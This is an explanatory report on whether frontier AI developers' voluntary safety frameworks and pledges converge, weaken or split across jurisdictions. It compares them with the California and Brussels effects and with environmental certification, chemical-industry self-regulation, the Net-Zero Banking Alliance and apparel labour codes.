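# Do AI developers' voluntary safety commitments spread across countries or split by jurisdiction?

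## AI safety promises and how company standards cross borders

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2023, several have published policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find any. Groups of companies have also signed safety pledges, usually at a government's invitation. The law requires companies to keep these promises in only a few places, if any. The companies sell their models in many countries, whose governments disagree on whether and how strictly to regulate AI. The promises could therefore settle into one worldwide standard, weaken as companies compete, or differ between jurisdictions. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied the same possibilities for rules on car emissions, corporate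 charters and food, and most of the concepts applied to AI come from that work.

### Frameworks, pledges and laws

A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 such frameworks, including those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

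Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. The company names a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and states what it will do if a model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show that ability, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

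A company has to test a model to know whether it has reached a threshold. It uses standard sets of tasks and red-teaming, in which experts look for ways to misuse the model or get around its restrictions. Safeguards limit what users can obtain, through filters on questions and answers, customer vetting, and release to a small group before everyone else. Security measures protect the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model outside the developer's control, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has made the weights public. Governance rules determine who in the company makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company discloses.

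The consequences of crossing a threshold differ considerably between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, Meta promised not to release a model with high risk and to stop developing one with critical risk. OpenAI would halt development at its critical level until the model met specified standards. NVIDIA scored models from 1 to 5 and required sign-off from a business unit leader at 4 and from an independent committee at 5. Unlike aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks typically don't quantify the risk itself.

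A joint pledge is a promise that several companies sign together, such as the one 16 developers made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A law adds an authority that can demand compliance. The two can overlap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Publishing a framework began as a voluntary practice and is now a legal duty for these companies in California. The Act also defines "frontier developer" more narrowly than everyday usage does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the definition depends on whether a developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with a large amount of computing power.

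Where no such law applies, a company can rewrite its framework at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the first from September 2023 and five from February 2026 or later. Any comparison between companies therefore holds only for a given date.

### Three outcomes and the evidence for each

Convergence means that companies in different countries come to follow the same standard. Good evidence would be that an American, a Chinese and a Korean developer test for the same dangers, set comparable thresholds and respond in comparable ways when a model crosses them, and that their practices differed more a few years earlier. Their use of the same terms would be much weaker evidence.

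In a race downward, companies lower their standards because rivals or governments elsewhere accept lower ones. This outcome is the hardest to establish because it depends on why a company changed its standards. A company that drops a test, for example, may have found a better one. Good evidence would be a company loosening its standards after a move by a rival or government, along with some sign that the two are connected, such as a stated reason or a clause that permits weaker safeguards when competitors lack them.

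Fragmentation means that standards differ by legal regime. Companies under different regimes may follow different standards, or one company may give European users protections it withholds elsewhere. The difference between NVIDIA's five scores and Meta's three levels is not evidence of fragmentation, since both companies are American.

Convergence and a race to the top or bottom can happen together. The political scientists Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, point out that a race in either direction can leave standards closer together or further apart, because some participants change their standards quickly and others hardly at all. Companies could well race downward and converge on a low standard. So a comparison needs to record both the level of standards and how much they vary.

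One also has to examine both what companies publish and what they do. Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for cases where an organisation adopts a standard on paper without changing its practice. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of inflated AI claims by Chinese companies, takes the idea from work by Meyer and Rowan in 1977. In AI, agreement on paper came early and required little of those who agreed. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found agreement on high-level principles, disagreement on what they meant, and almost no means of enforcement.

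Companies that make the same promise can still act differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against the White House's voluntary AI commitments of 2023. Of these, 12 earned a point for advancing safety research, but only 5 earned one for reporting safety evaluations. This may be partly because companies might well do safety research anyway, whereas a published evaluation can embarrass them.

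There is less evidence on whether developers follow their safety frameworks in practice. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised audits. By their own account, several developers acted on their frameworks in 2025, applying heightened safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or might do so on further testing.

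### The race to the bottom and the California effect

The fear of a race to the bottom began with corporate law. An American company can incorporate in any state and do business in all the others, so states competed for revenue from incorporations by relaxing their rules, and Delaware won with the rules most favourable to managers. Critics of globalisation extended this "Delaware effect" to countries. They argued that as capital moves more freely, governments must weaken labour and environmental protection to keep or attract investment.

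Most of the research that Vogel and Kagan reviewed went against this prediction. Strict environmental rules had little influence on where firms located, partly because compliance was fairly cheap for most of them. After decades of liberalisation, the air in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States had become cleaner. Governments may still have raised standards by less than their citizens wanted because they worried about competitiveness, and Vogel and Kagan concede that this effect is difficult to measure. The same difficulty arises with AI, because a company's safety framework may become stricter every year and still be laxer than the one it would have written without rivals, which nobody can observe.

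David Vogel's alternative, from his 1995 book *Trading Up*, is the California effect, named after a state with a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. Firms that want to sell there must meet its standards. Once they have paid to do so, they save money by making one product for every market. They also have a reason to lobby their home government for the same rule, since it burdens domestic competitors that have not yet adjusted. Environmentalists want the rule for different reasons, so the two groups become allies.

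Vogel and Kagan give four conditions that make the effect more likely: the rule covers a product rather than how it is made; the stricter country's market is large relative to the laxer country's; the change costs little compared with the value of market access; and a major export market has significantly stricter rules than the home market. The distinction between product and process has attracted the most argument. Steel from a dirty furnace looks and performs like steel from a clean one, so the buyer's country has little influence over which furnace is used. AI promises include both kinds, since a filter on a model's answers is part of the product and a rule on when to halt training is part of the process.

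Car exhaust standards have been the main test case. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied their adoption in 129 countries over twenty years and found what looked like a race to the top among both poor and rich countries. She attributed it to countries' efforts to stay competitive in export markets. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, likewise found evidence consistent with trading up where developing countries exported cars and components to stricter markets. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the overall cost of pollution abatement in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. These results are compatible because exhaust standards apply to the car itself, while much abatement spending presumably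 goes on factories, where the theory predicts little effect.

### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union (EU) rules beyond the EU through its market power. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Bradford (2012) argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to exert such influence alone across many areas of law. In de facto diffusion, a company applies an EU rule in places where it is not law, while in de jure diffusion, another government copies the rule into its own law. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) described companies as adjusting first. Governments may follow, often after lobbying by those companies, but much business can follow EU rules even where other states' laws remain different.

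The theory has five conditions. The first is the size of the EU market relative to a firm's other options. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms or shut them out. The third is that the EU's standards must be the strictest, or at least stricter on some point, since otherwise firms elsewhere have nothing to adjust to. The fourth is that the targets must be inelastic, meaning they can't leave. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules on food or toys, but a company facing a high tax on financial transactions can trade in another city.

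These four conditions explain why a foreign company obeys the EU inside the EU. It will apply the same rule in Brazil only if a fifth condition holds, which Bradford calls non-divisibility: the firm cannot keep different standards in different markets, or would lose money by doing so. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical or economic. American farmers found it too costly to keep genetically modified crops apart from the rest between field and ship, so they grew only varieties that the EU had approved. Wages are at the other extreme, because a company can easily pay a European minimum wage in Europe and a lower one elsewhere.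 Divisibility can also change, since a firm that dislikes a strict rule has a reason to invent ways of separating its markets. For AI, divisibility has to be judged separately for each measure.

Evidence for the two forms of the effect is uneven. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected both for parts of the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. They also noted that companies often adjust to American and Californian rules and then lobby for similar laws abroad, but that this had been demonstrated for only one piece of EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, written after the Act had passed, was more sceptical. He argued that many countries lack the expertise to copy its technical provisions and that some legislators deliberately avoid following the EU.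 Companies may also lobby against European rules abroad if they find them cumbersome or can sell different versions of their products in different markets.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows the choice that a strict law forces on a company. A firm earns 30 in a strict market and 70 in the rest of the world. Complying in the strict market costs 4. The firm can then either extend the same standard to all other markets for 6 more, or spend 5 to build and maintain a second, laxer version for those markets.

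| Invented case | One strict standard everywhere | Two versions | Leave the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version costs 5 | 90 | 91 | 70 |
| Second version costs 9 | 90 | 87 | 70 |
| Second version costs 5, strict market earns only 3 | 63 | 64 | 70 |

In the first case the firm splits its product, which leaves it better off by 1 than a single standard would. If the second version cost 9, the firm would choose a single standard. If the strict market earned only 3, the firm would leave, because complying would cost more than that. The firm stays in the strict market only if revenue there covers the cost of compliance. If it stays, it makes a second version when that costs less than extending the strict standard to its other markets.

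Siegmann and Anderljung state the comparison more generally, counting only markets outside the strict one. A single standard is the better choice when

*R*<sub>c</sub> − *V*<sub>c</sub> > *R*<sub>n</sub> − *V*<sub>n</sub> − *F*<sub>n</sub> − *D*

*R* is revenue and *V* is the compliance cost that varies with sales. The subscripts c and n refer to the compliant and non-compliant products. *F*<sub>n</sub> is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the non-compliant product, and *D* is the cost of duplication. The fixed cost of meeting the strict rule is left out because the firm has already paid it. In the invented example, the left side is 70 − 6 = 64 and the right side is 70 − 5 = 65.

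Changes in revenue can determine which option is more profitable. If foreign customers take compliance as a mark of quality and spend 2 more, the single standard yields 92 and beats separate versions. If the safeguards irritate them and they spend 3 less, it yields 87 and does much worse than separate versions. The formula also holds only if a product that meets the strict rule meets everyone else's. If two governments made incompatible demands, the company would need separate versions whatever the cost.

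### Standards without a law

Without the law, the firm earns 100 with no standard and 90 with one, so it would keep a voluntary standard only if doing so brought benefits of more than 10. With the law in the strict market, applying the standard worldwide earned only 1 less than splitting by market, so any benefit above 1 would have made the worldwide standard worthwhile. A law in one country can therefore make it much cheaper for a firm to keep its promise in all the others.

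Buyers are one possible source of the missing 10. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if the market demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. Investors and staff can press a company towards caution or away from it. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), speed brings advantages in funding, hiring and market position. Those who pay for good conduct also don't always get it. The study of Chinese companies cites evidence that firms which exaggerated their use of AI obtained bank loans more easily. Those claims were about capability rather than safety, but lenders who can't check claims about capability are unlikely to be much better at checking claims about safety. There is little direct evidence of how buyers, investors or staff have affected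 AI safety standards.

Standards can spread without customer demand when companies copy their peers. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008), reviewing research on regulation, cite this kind of spread, along with market-driven trading up, as an answer to the race-to-the-bottom view. A company may copy a rival's framework because the work is already done, or because lacking one looks bad. The White House study found that high scorers tended to belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership may spread good practice, or careful companies may be the ones that join. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a market with few large firms makes this easier, because all of them can adopt the strict version together and none falls behind.

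Companies may also make pledges to forestall regulation, in which case a rival's behaviour matters a great deal. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the standard costs the firm 10 and brings benefits of 12: 5 from customers, 3 from easier recruitment and 4 from a legislature that holds back while the industry appears to police itself. The firm keeps its standard. If a competitor then drops its own and the legislature starts drafting a law, the firm loses the 4. The remaining 8 doesn't cover the cost, so the firm does better to drop its standard too until the law takes effect. But defection need not spread. If cautious customers worth 3 leave the competitor for the firm, its benefits rise to 11 and it keeps its standard.

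*Epistemic Norms* describes the same trap for one measure, letting hostile outsiders try to refute a company's safety claims. A laboratory that takes on this burden alone is at a disadvantage to its competitors, so each waits for the others. The argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than observations of what laboratories do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave under such pressure. The experiment paired 338 participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results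 did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. That result held in every version of the model. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this finding is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The participants were individuals playing a short game, without the customers or legislatures that companies must answer to. If companies behave like them, safety standards should loosen first at developers that have fallen behind, and soon after a rival has loosened its own.

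## Environmental standards: factory certification, chemicals and banks' climate pledges

Companies made voluntary environmental promises long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks, and researchers can check some of those promises against measured pollution. ISO 14001 is a certificate that a factory earns from an outside auditor. Responsible Care is a code that the American chemical industry's trade association made a condition of membership. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a joint pledge by banks in many countries. Of the three, it most resembles the pledges AI developers have signed.

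### What ISO 14001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body made up of national standards institutes, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. The standard covers environmental management systems, meaning the policies, staff and records a company uses to manage its effects on the environment. Berliner and Prakash (2013) explain in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* that a company seeking certification must write an environmental policy that senior management approves, set measurable targets, review its progress, train its staff and put a top manager in charge. It must also commit to obeying domestic law, even where the authorities do not enforce it, and to adopting the best available environmental technology. An accredited auditor inspects the system at the start and every year after that.

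The standard sets no limit on pollution. In principle, two factories that make the same product can both be certified even if one emits far more than the other. The standard is based on the assumption that a company with good management systems will pollute less. Many AI safety frameworks likewise set procedures rather than a limit on risk.

Certification costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, according to an estimate that Berliner and Prakash cite, but many companies paid for it. In December 1999 there were 14,106 certified facilities, with 52% in Western Europe, 36% in Asia and only 4.5% in the United States. Ten years later there were more than 220,000 in over 150 countries, including 55,316 in China, which had more than any other country. Of the 129 countries that Berliner and Prakash studied, 52 had no certified facility in 1997, and only three had none in 2007.

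### Export markets and foreign investors

The theory of the California effect would not have predicted this, since ISO 14001 covers a process rather than a product. But corporate buyers can also set process requirements in their purchase contracts, and General Motors, Ford and BMW all required their overseas suppliers to obtain the certificate.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, looked for this kind of pressure in data on 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged adoption in countries whose main export markets had already adopted the standard. In *Investing Up*, Prakash and Potoski (2007) studied foreign direct investment in 98 countries, 74 of them developing, from 1996 to 2002. Investment was associated with more certificates only when it came from countries where certification was already common. The total amount of foreign investment a country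 received made no difference.

They concluded that multinationals can carry practices stricter than local law into the countries where they invest. But they also found that the same process can keep countries' practices different, because a country whose investors come from places with few certificates faces no such pressure. A standard that spreads through trade and investment may therefore make practices converge among close partners without changing them elsewhere.

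Berliner and Prakash measured a country's exposure to this pressure with a weighted average:

*E*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *C*<sub>j</sub> × (*X*<sub>ij</sub> / *X*<sub>i</sub>)

*E* is the exposure of country *i*, *C* is the number of certified facilities in its trading partner *j*, and the fraction is the share of *i*'s exports that goes to *j*. A country that sends 80% of its exports to a partner with 10,000 certified facilities and 20% to a partner with 500 has an exposure of 8,100. If the shares were reversed, its exposure would be 2,400. The question is whether countries with higher exposure later gain more certificates than otherwise similar countries with lower exposure.

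Berliner and Prakash studied 129 countries between 1997 and 2009 and found that foreign customers encouraged factories to get environmental certificates only where corruption was high, which they treat as a sign that environmental law goes unenforced. They argue that foreign customers cannot see inside a factory and so judge it partly by its country's reputation. A certificate therefore helps a clean factory more in a badly governed country than in a well-governed one, where the factory already benefits from the regulators' reputation.

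The effect was modest. In an otherwise average country with about as much corruption as Nigeria or Paraguay, raising export exposure from one standard deviation below the mean to one above was associated with 3.27 more certificates. The same change in investment exposure was associated with 1.69 more. The median number of certificates in the data was 18. The export effect disappeared at roughly the corruption level of Slovenia or Uruguay, and the investment effect at roughly that of Brazil or Turkey.

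Foreign customers had the most influence in the countries where the threat of regulation was least credible. That threat therefore can't have been necessary everywhere, which is some evidence against the idea that companies make promises mainly to hold off legislation. Even so, corrupt countries had fewer certificates overall than well-governed ones.

Delmas and Montiel (2008), however, found no significant effect of trade on ISO 14001 adoption among chemical companies in 113 countries from 2000 to 2003. Adoption was higher where businesses had experience with earlier voluntary standards, including Responsible Care, where governments were committed to such standards, and where international campaign groups were active. A company that already runs one management system can presumably add another at lower cost.

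Customers' wealth also seems to matter. Developing countries gained certificates by exporting to countries with high incomes or education levels, but not by exporting to other countries, even those where certification was common.

Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled twenty years of published results. They found substantial publication bias, meaning results that showed an effect were more likely to be published than results that showed none. An effect of exports remained after they corrected for this bias. It is therefore fairly well established that exporters adopt the standard more readily, although the early studies probably overstated the effect.

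### One standard for every factory

Multinationals can easily apply different environmental standards at different factories, and one would expect them to do so. In *Do Corporate Global Environmental Standards Create or Destroy Market Value?*, Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000) examined how investors valued these companies.

*Corporate environmental standards create market value* (2008), a summary by the business school TIAS, describes a study that followed 89 manufacturing and mining companies from 1994 to 1997. All were in the Standard & Poor's 500 index, had their headquarters in the United States and operated in countries with income per head below $8,000, where environmental regulation tends to be weak. Dowell, one of the researchers, reported in Benefits Canada that only about 30% of the companies adopted the lowest standard that local rules allowed. Most applied an internal standard worldwide,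 although no law required it and they could easily have varied their standards by country.

The companies with a global standard were also worth about $10 billion more than companies that followed local rules, after controls for other influences on market value. That seems too much for an environmental policy alone to have produced. According to INFORMS's *Tough Environmental Standards Yield Unexpected Profits for Multinationals, Study Reports* (2000), a release from the journal's publisher, the controls included physical assets, capital structure and how multinational a company was. None of these measures how well a company is run, and a well-run company may both earn more and take more care over pollution.

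edie's *Tough environmental standards lead to high profits* reported that the researchers also could not determine whether standards adopted in one year led to a higher company value in the next. One explanation they suggested was that weaker companies accept lax standards for short-term financial gain, in which case low value would cause the lax standards.

The study supports the more limited claim that strict worldwide standards did not visibly make these companies less valuable. This matters because the fear of a race to the bottom assumes that investors punish companies for restraint. But the evidence covers large American companies in the 1990s, and their environmental policies rather than each factory's emissions.

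### Whether certified factories behave differently

Several studies suggest that ISO 14001 certification improves environmental practice. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Berliner and Prakash cite a study of 316 American electronics facilities that linked certification to lower toxic emissions, and one of 236 Mexican firms in which certified firms complied better with the law. Another study found that certified facilities in Japan were 40% more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance, which may be one way the standard spreads.

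But companies choose whether to seek certification, and careful ones may be more willing to seek it. How far the results can be credited to the standard depends on how well each study accounts for that choice.

There is also direct reason to suspect decoupling. Facilities with the same ISO 14001 certificate differ in how thoroughly they implement the standard, which affects the results. Customers who see only the certificate can't tell which facilities are careless. Auditors are supposed to catch those facilities, but their clients pay them, and Berliner and Prakash mention anecdotal evidence that they seldom fail a client. Factory labour audits have the same weakness.

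Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that whether ISO 14001 reduces pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. They offer this as a reason why the same programme can look effective in one place and useless in another. The spread of ISO 14001 is therefore good evidence that companies adopted the same certificate, but much weaker evidence that they reached similar levels of environmental protection.

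### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company therefore suffered when others were careless, and it could do little about this alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

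King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. Like ISO 14001, it set no pollution levels. Its pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves once a year and their chief executives signed the results, whereas ISO 14001 uses outside auditors. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but at that time had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

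Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected members to improve because they would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, adopt new norms and share good practice. Others expected companies with poor records to join for the sake of their reputations and then do little. When good and bad companies belong to the same programme, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, so the bad ones face less pressure.

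King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Responsible Care members were larger than other firms and often worked in dirtier branches of the industry, so King and Lenox estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size, its branch and the year, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

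The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members on the relative measure. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which removes stable differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. The estimate from such a model depends on firms that joined or left, and there were few of them, as membership grew only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm and more confident that it had not helped.

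The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, compared with about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it, in which case it improved the industry mainly through non-members.

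Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, they used, among other methods, conditions at a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up that plant. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible cause.

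They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing several years of progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not pass from one of a company's plants to another. If it did, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner too and the programme would look better than it was, so such transfers could not explain the increase.

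The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution on average. It found a 7–9% increase in the intensity of toxic air pollution, but only in some versions of the model.

| Analysis | Plants and years | Allowance for who joins | Members compared with non-members |
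|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox, basic model | 3,606; 1987–1996 | Controls for size, visibility and past emissions | Slower improvement |
| King and Lenox, fixed effects | 3,606; 1987–1996 | Compares each firm with itself | No significant difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, draft | 2,735; 1988–2001 | Conditions at other plants; earlier membership | No reduction; air pollution intensity 7–9% higher in some versions |
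| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, published | 3,278; 1988–2001 | Conditions at other plants; earlier membership | Pollution 15.9% higher |

None of these analyses found that membership reduced pollution. Membership may have increased it, possibly because members felt less pressure from campaigners and regulators once they had joined a respected programme.

### Outside auditors for the chemical industry

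Both pairs of researchers pointed to the lack of outside checks. King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Earlier researchers had judged the institute very successful. It had few members, they did not compete much on price, and it was backed by a government regulator that could close a plant. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders.

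The chemical industry moved towards outside verification. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system and a mandatory, externally verified security programme had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification.

There are signs that the changes helped. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, one of the programme's earlier critics, wrote that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the amount of toxic chemicals they generated. He also reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. That rise shows why companies value the programme, but it would have happened even if the public only believed that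 plants were safer.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for companies outside the programme. Non-members improved faster than members in the 1990s, so members' cuts alone don't show what the audits achieved.

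The comparison suggests that a common AI framework without outside checks could make matters worse if customers and governments take it as proof of safety and stop asking questions. ISO 14001 had auditors from the beginning, but factories could still be certified without following the standard in practice. An AI auditor would help only if it could see what a developer does and had some independence from the company paying it.

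### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative. Each member promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions associated with its loans and investments to net zero by 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals from the atmosphere. Members also promised to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the most polluting industries. The alliance did not certify banks. Members chose their own targets within common guidelines, which required the targets to be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The six largest American banks had all joined by the end of 2021, and membership eventually passed 140.

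Opposition in the United States began well before the change of administration. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general demanded documents from the six banks about their membership. Critics called the alliance a boycott of fossil fuel companies and said it might have broken competition law. None of the six banks left then.

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and six large US banks left the alliance before he took office. Goldman Sachs withdrew in early December, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America later that month, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase in the first week of January 2025. Canada's largest banks began leaving in mid-January, and several of Japan's left in March. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their targets with 1.5°C. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. At the end of August the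 alliance suspended its work and asked its members to vote on replacing membership with a set of guidelines, and it closed in October.

American politics very probably explains the first departures. Six competing banks stayed through two years of state investigations, then left within about five weeks of one another, just after an election. No new law required them to leave. Expecting a hostile federal government as well as hostile states seems to have been enough.

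The later departures are harder to explain. Large Canadian, Japanese, British and Swiss banks do a lot of business in the United States and could have feared the same politicians. They could also have left because their rivals had. Barclays cited the departure of most global banks, saying the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The order of departure doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the banks with the most American business also compete most closely with American banks. Some banks may also have left because targets that looked achievable in 2021 had become harder to meet as governments slowed their climate policies.

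Probably, political pressure in one country started the alliance's collapse and the departure of competitors carried it further. Most large banks in the European Union stayed until late in the process, which suggests that the pledge split by jurisdiction for a time, but the alliance then closed for them too. When the most important members leave a joint pledge, the organisation behind it can disappear even for companies whose own governments never objected.

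### What the banks kept

Membership in the alliance did not reliably show what an individual bank still promised. Most banks that left said they would keep their targets, and HSBC and Barclays restated their aim of reaching net zero by 2050. In February 2025 Wells Fargo, which had also left, dropped both its 2050 goal for the emissions it financed and its 2030 targets for particular industries. That same month HSBC, which was still a member, delayed its separate goal of net zero in its own operations and supply chain from 2030 to 2050.

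A bank's net-zero commitment may have been an equally poor guide to its lending. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared European loans from banks that had made net-zero commitments with loans from banks that had not. Banks without commitments reduced credit to the industries the committed banks had singled out about as much as the committed banks did. Companies that borrowed from committed banks were also no more likely to set climate targets. If the same is true of lending elsewhere, the departures of 2024 and 2025 ended a shared public promise but did little to change who received loans.

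## Labour codes: supplier audits and the Bangladesh factory safety agreement

In the 1990s, clothing and footwear brands began to promise decent working conditions in factories they did not own. Unlike a bank, which can meet a climate target by changing its own lending, a shoe brand has to get hundreds of independent suppliers to treat their workers better, often in countries where the government rarely enforces its labour laws. Most brands wrote codes of conduct and sent auditors to check whether suppliers followed them. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, many brands also agreed to enforce safety rules jointly, and some accepted legally binding arbitration.

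### Codes of conduct and audits

Nike's history shows why brands came to need such codes. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) describes how the company began in the 1960s as an importer of Japanese running shoes and looked for cheaper countries whenever costs rose. By 1982, 86% of its athletic shoes came from South Korea and Taiwan. Nike later urged its main suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s, more than 800 factories in 51 countries made its products. These factories employed over 600,000 workers, compared with about 24,000 at Nike itself.

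In the early and mid-1990s, Nike faced scrutiny over allegations that its suppliers abused their workers. Nike first denied responsibility, but from 1997 it audited suppliers against its own code, according to *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009). It was also the first company in its industry to publish a list of its supplier factories, and Adidas and other competitors followed. The World Bank estimated that there were about 1,000 corporate codes by 2003.

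Many codes start from the core standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. These standards protect the right to form unions and bargain collectively, and prohibit forced labour, child labour and discrimination. The codes differ more in their details. Some brands specify the exact position of fire extinguishers, and Locke and colleagues learned in interviews that suppliers moved theirs depending on which brand's auditor was coming, so a factory could pass every audit without becoming any safer.

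In an audit, one or two inspectors usually visit the factory, examine its records, look around the production floor and interview people. They then list the violations, and the brand decides whether to demand improvements, order another visit or buy less. The quality of audits varies widely. Some inspectors talk to workers away from the factory, while others don't talk to workers at all. Inspectors range from experienced professionals to recent graduates whose main qualification is a foreign language or a passion for labour rights.

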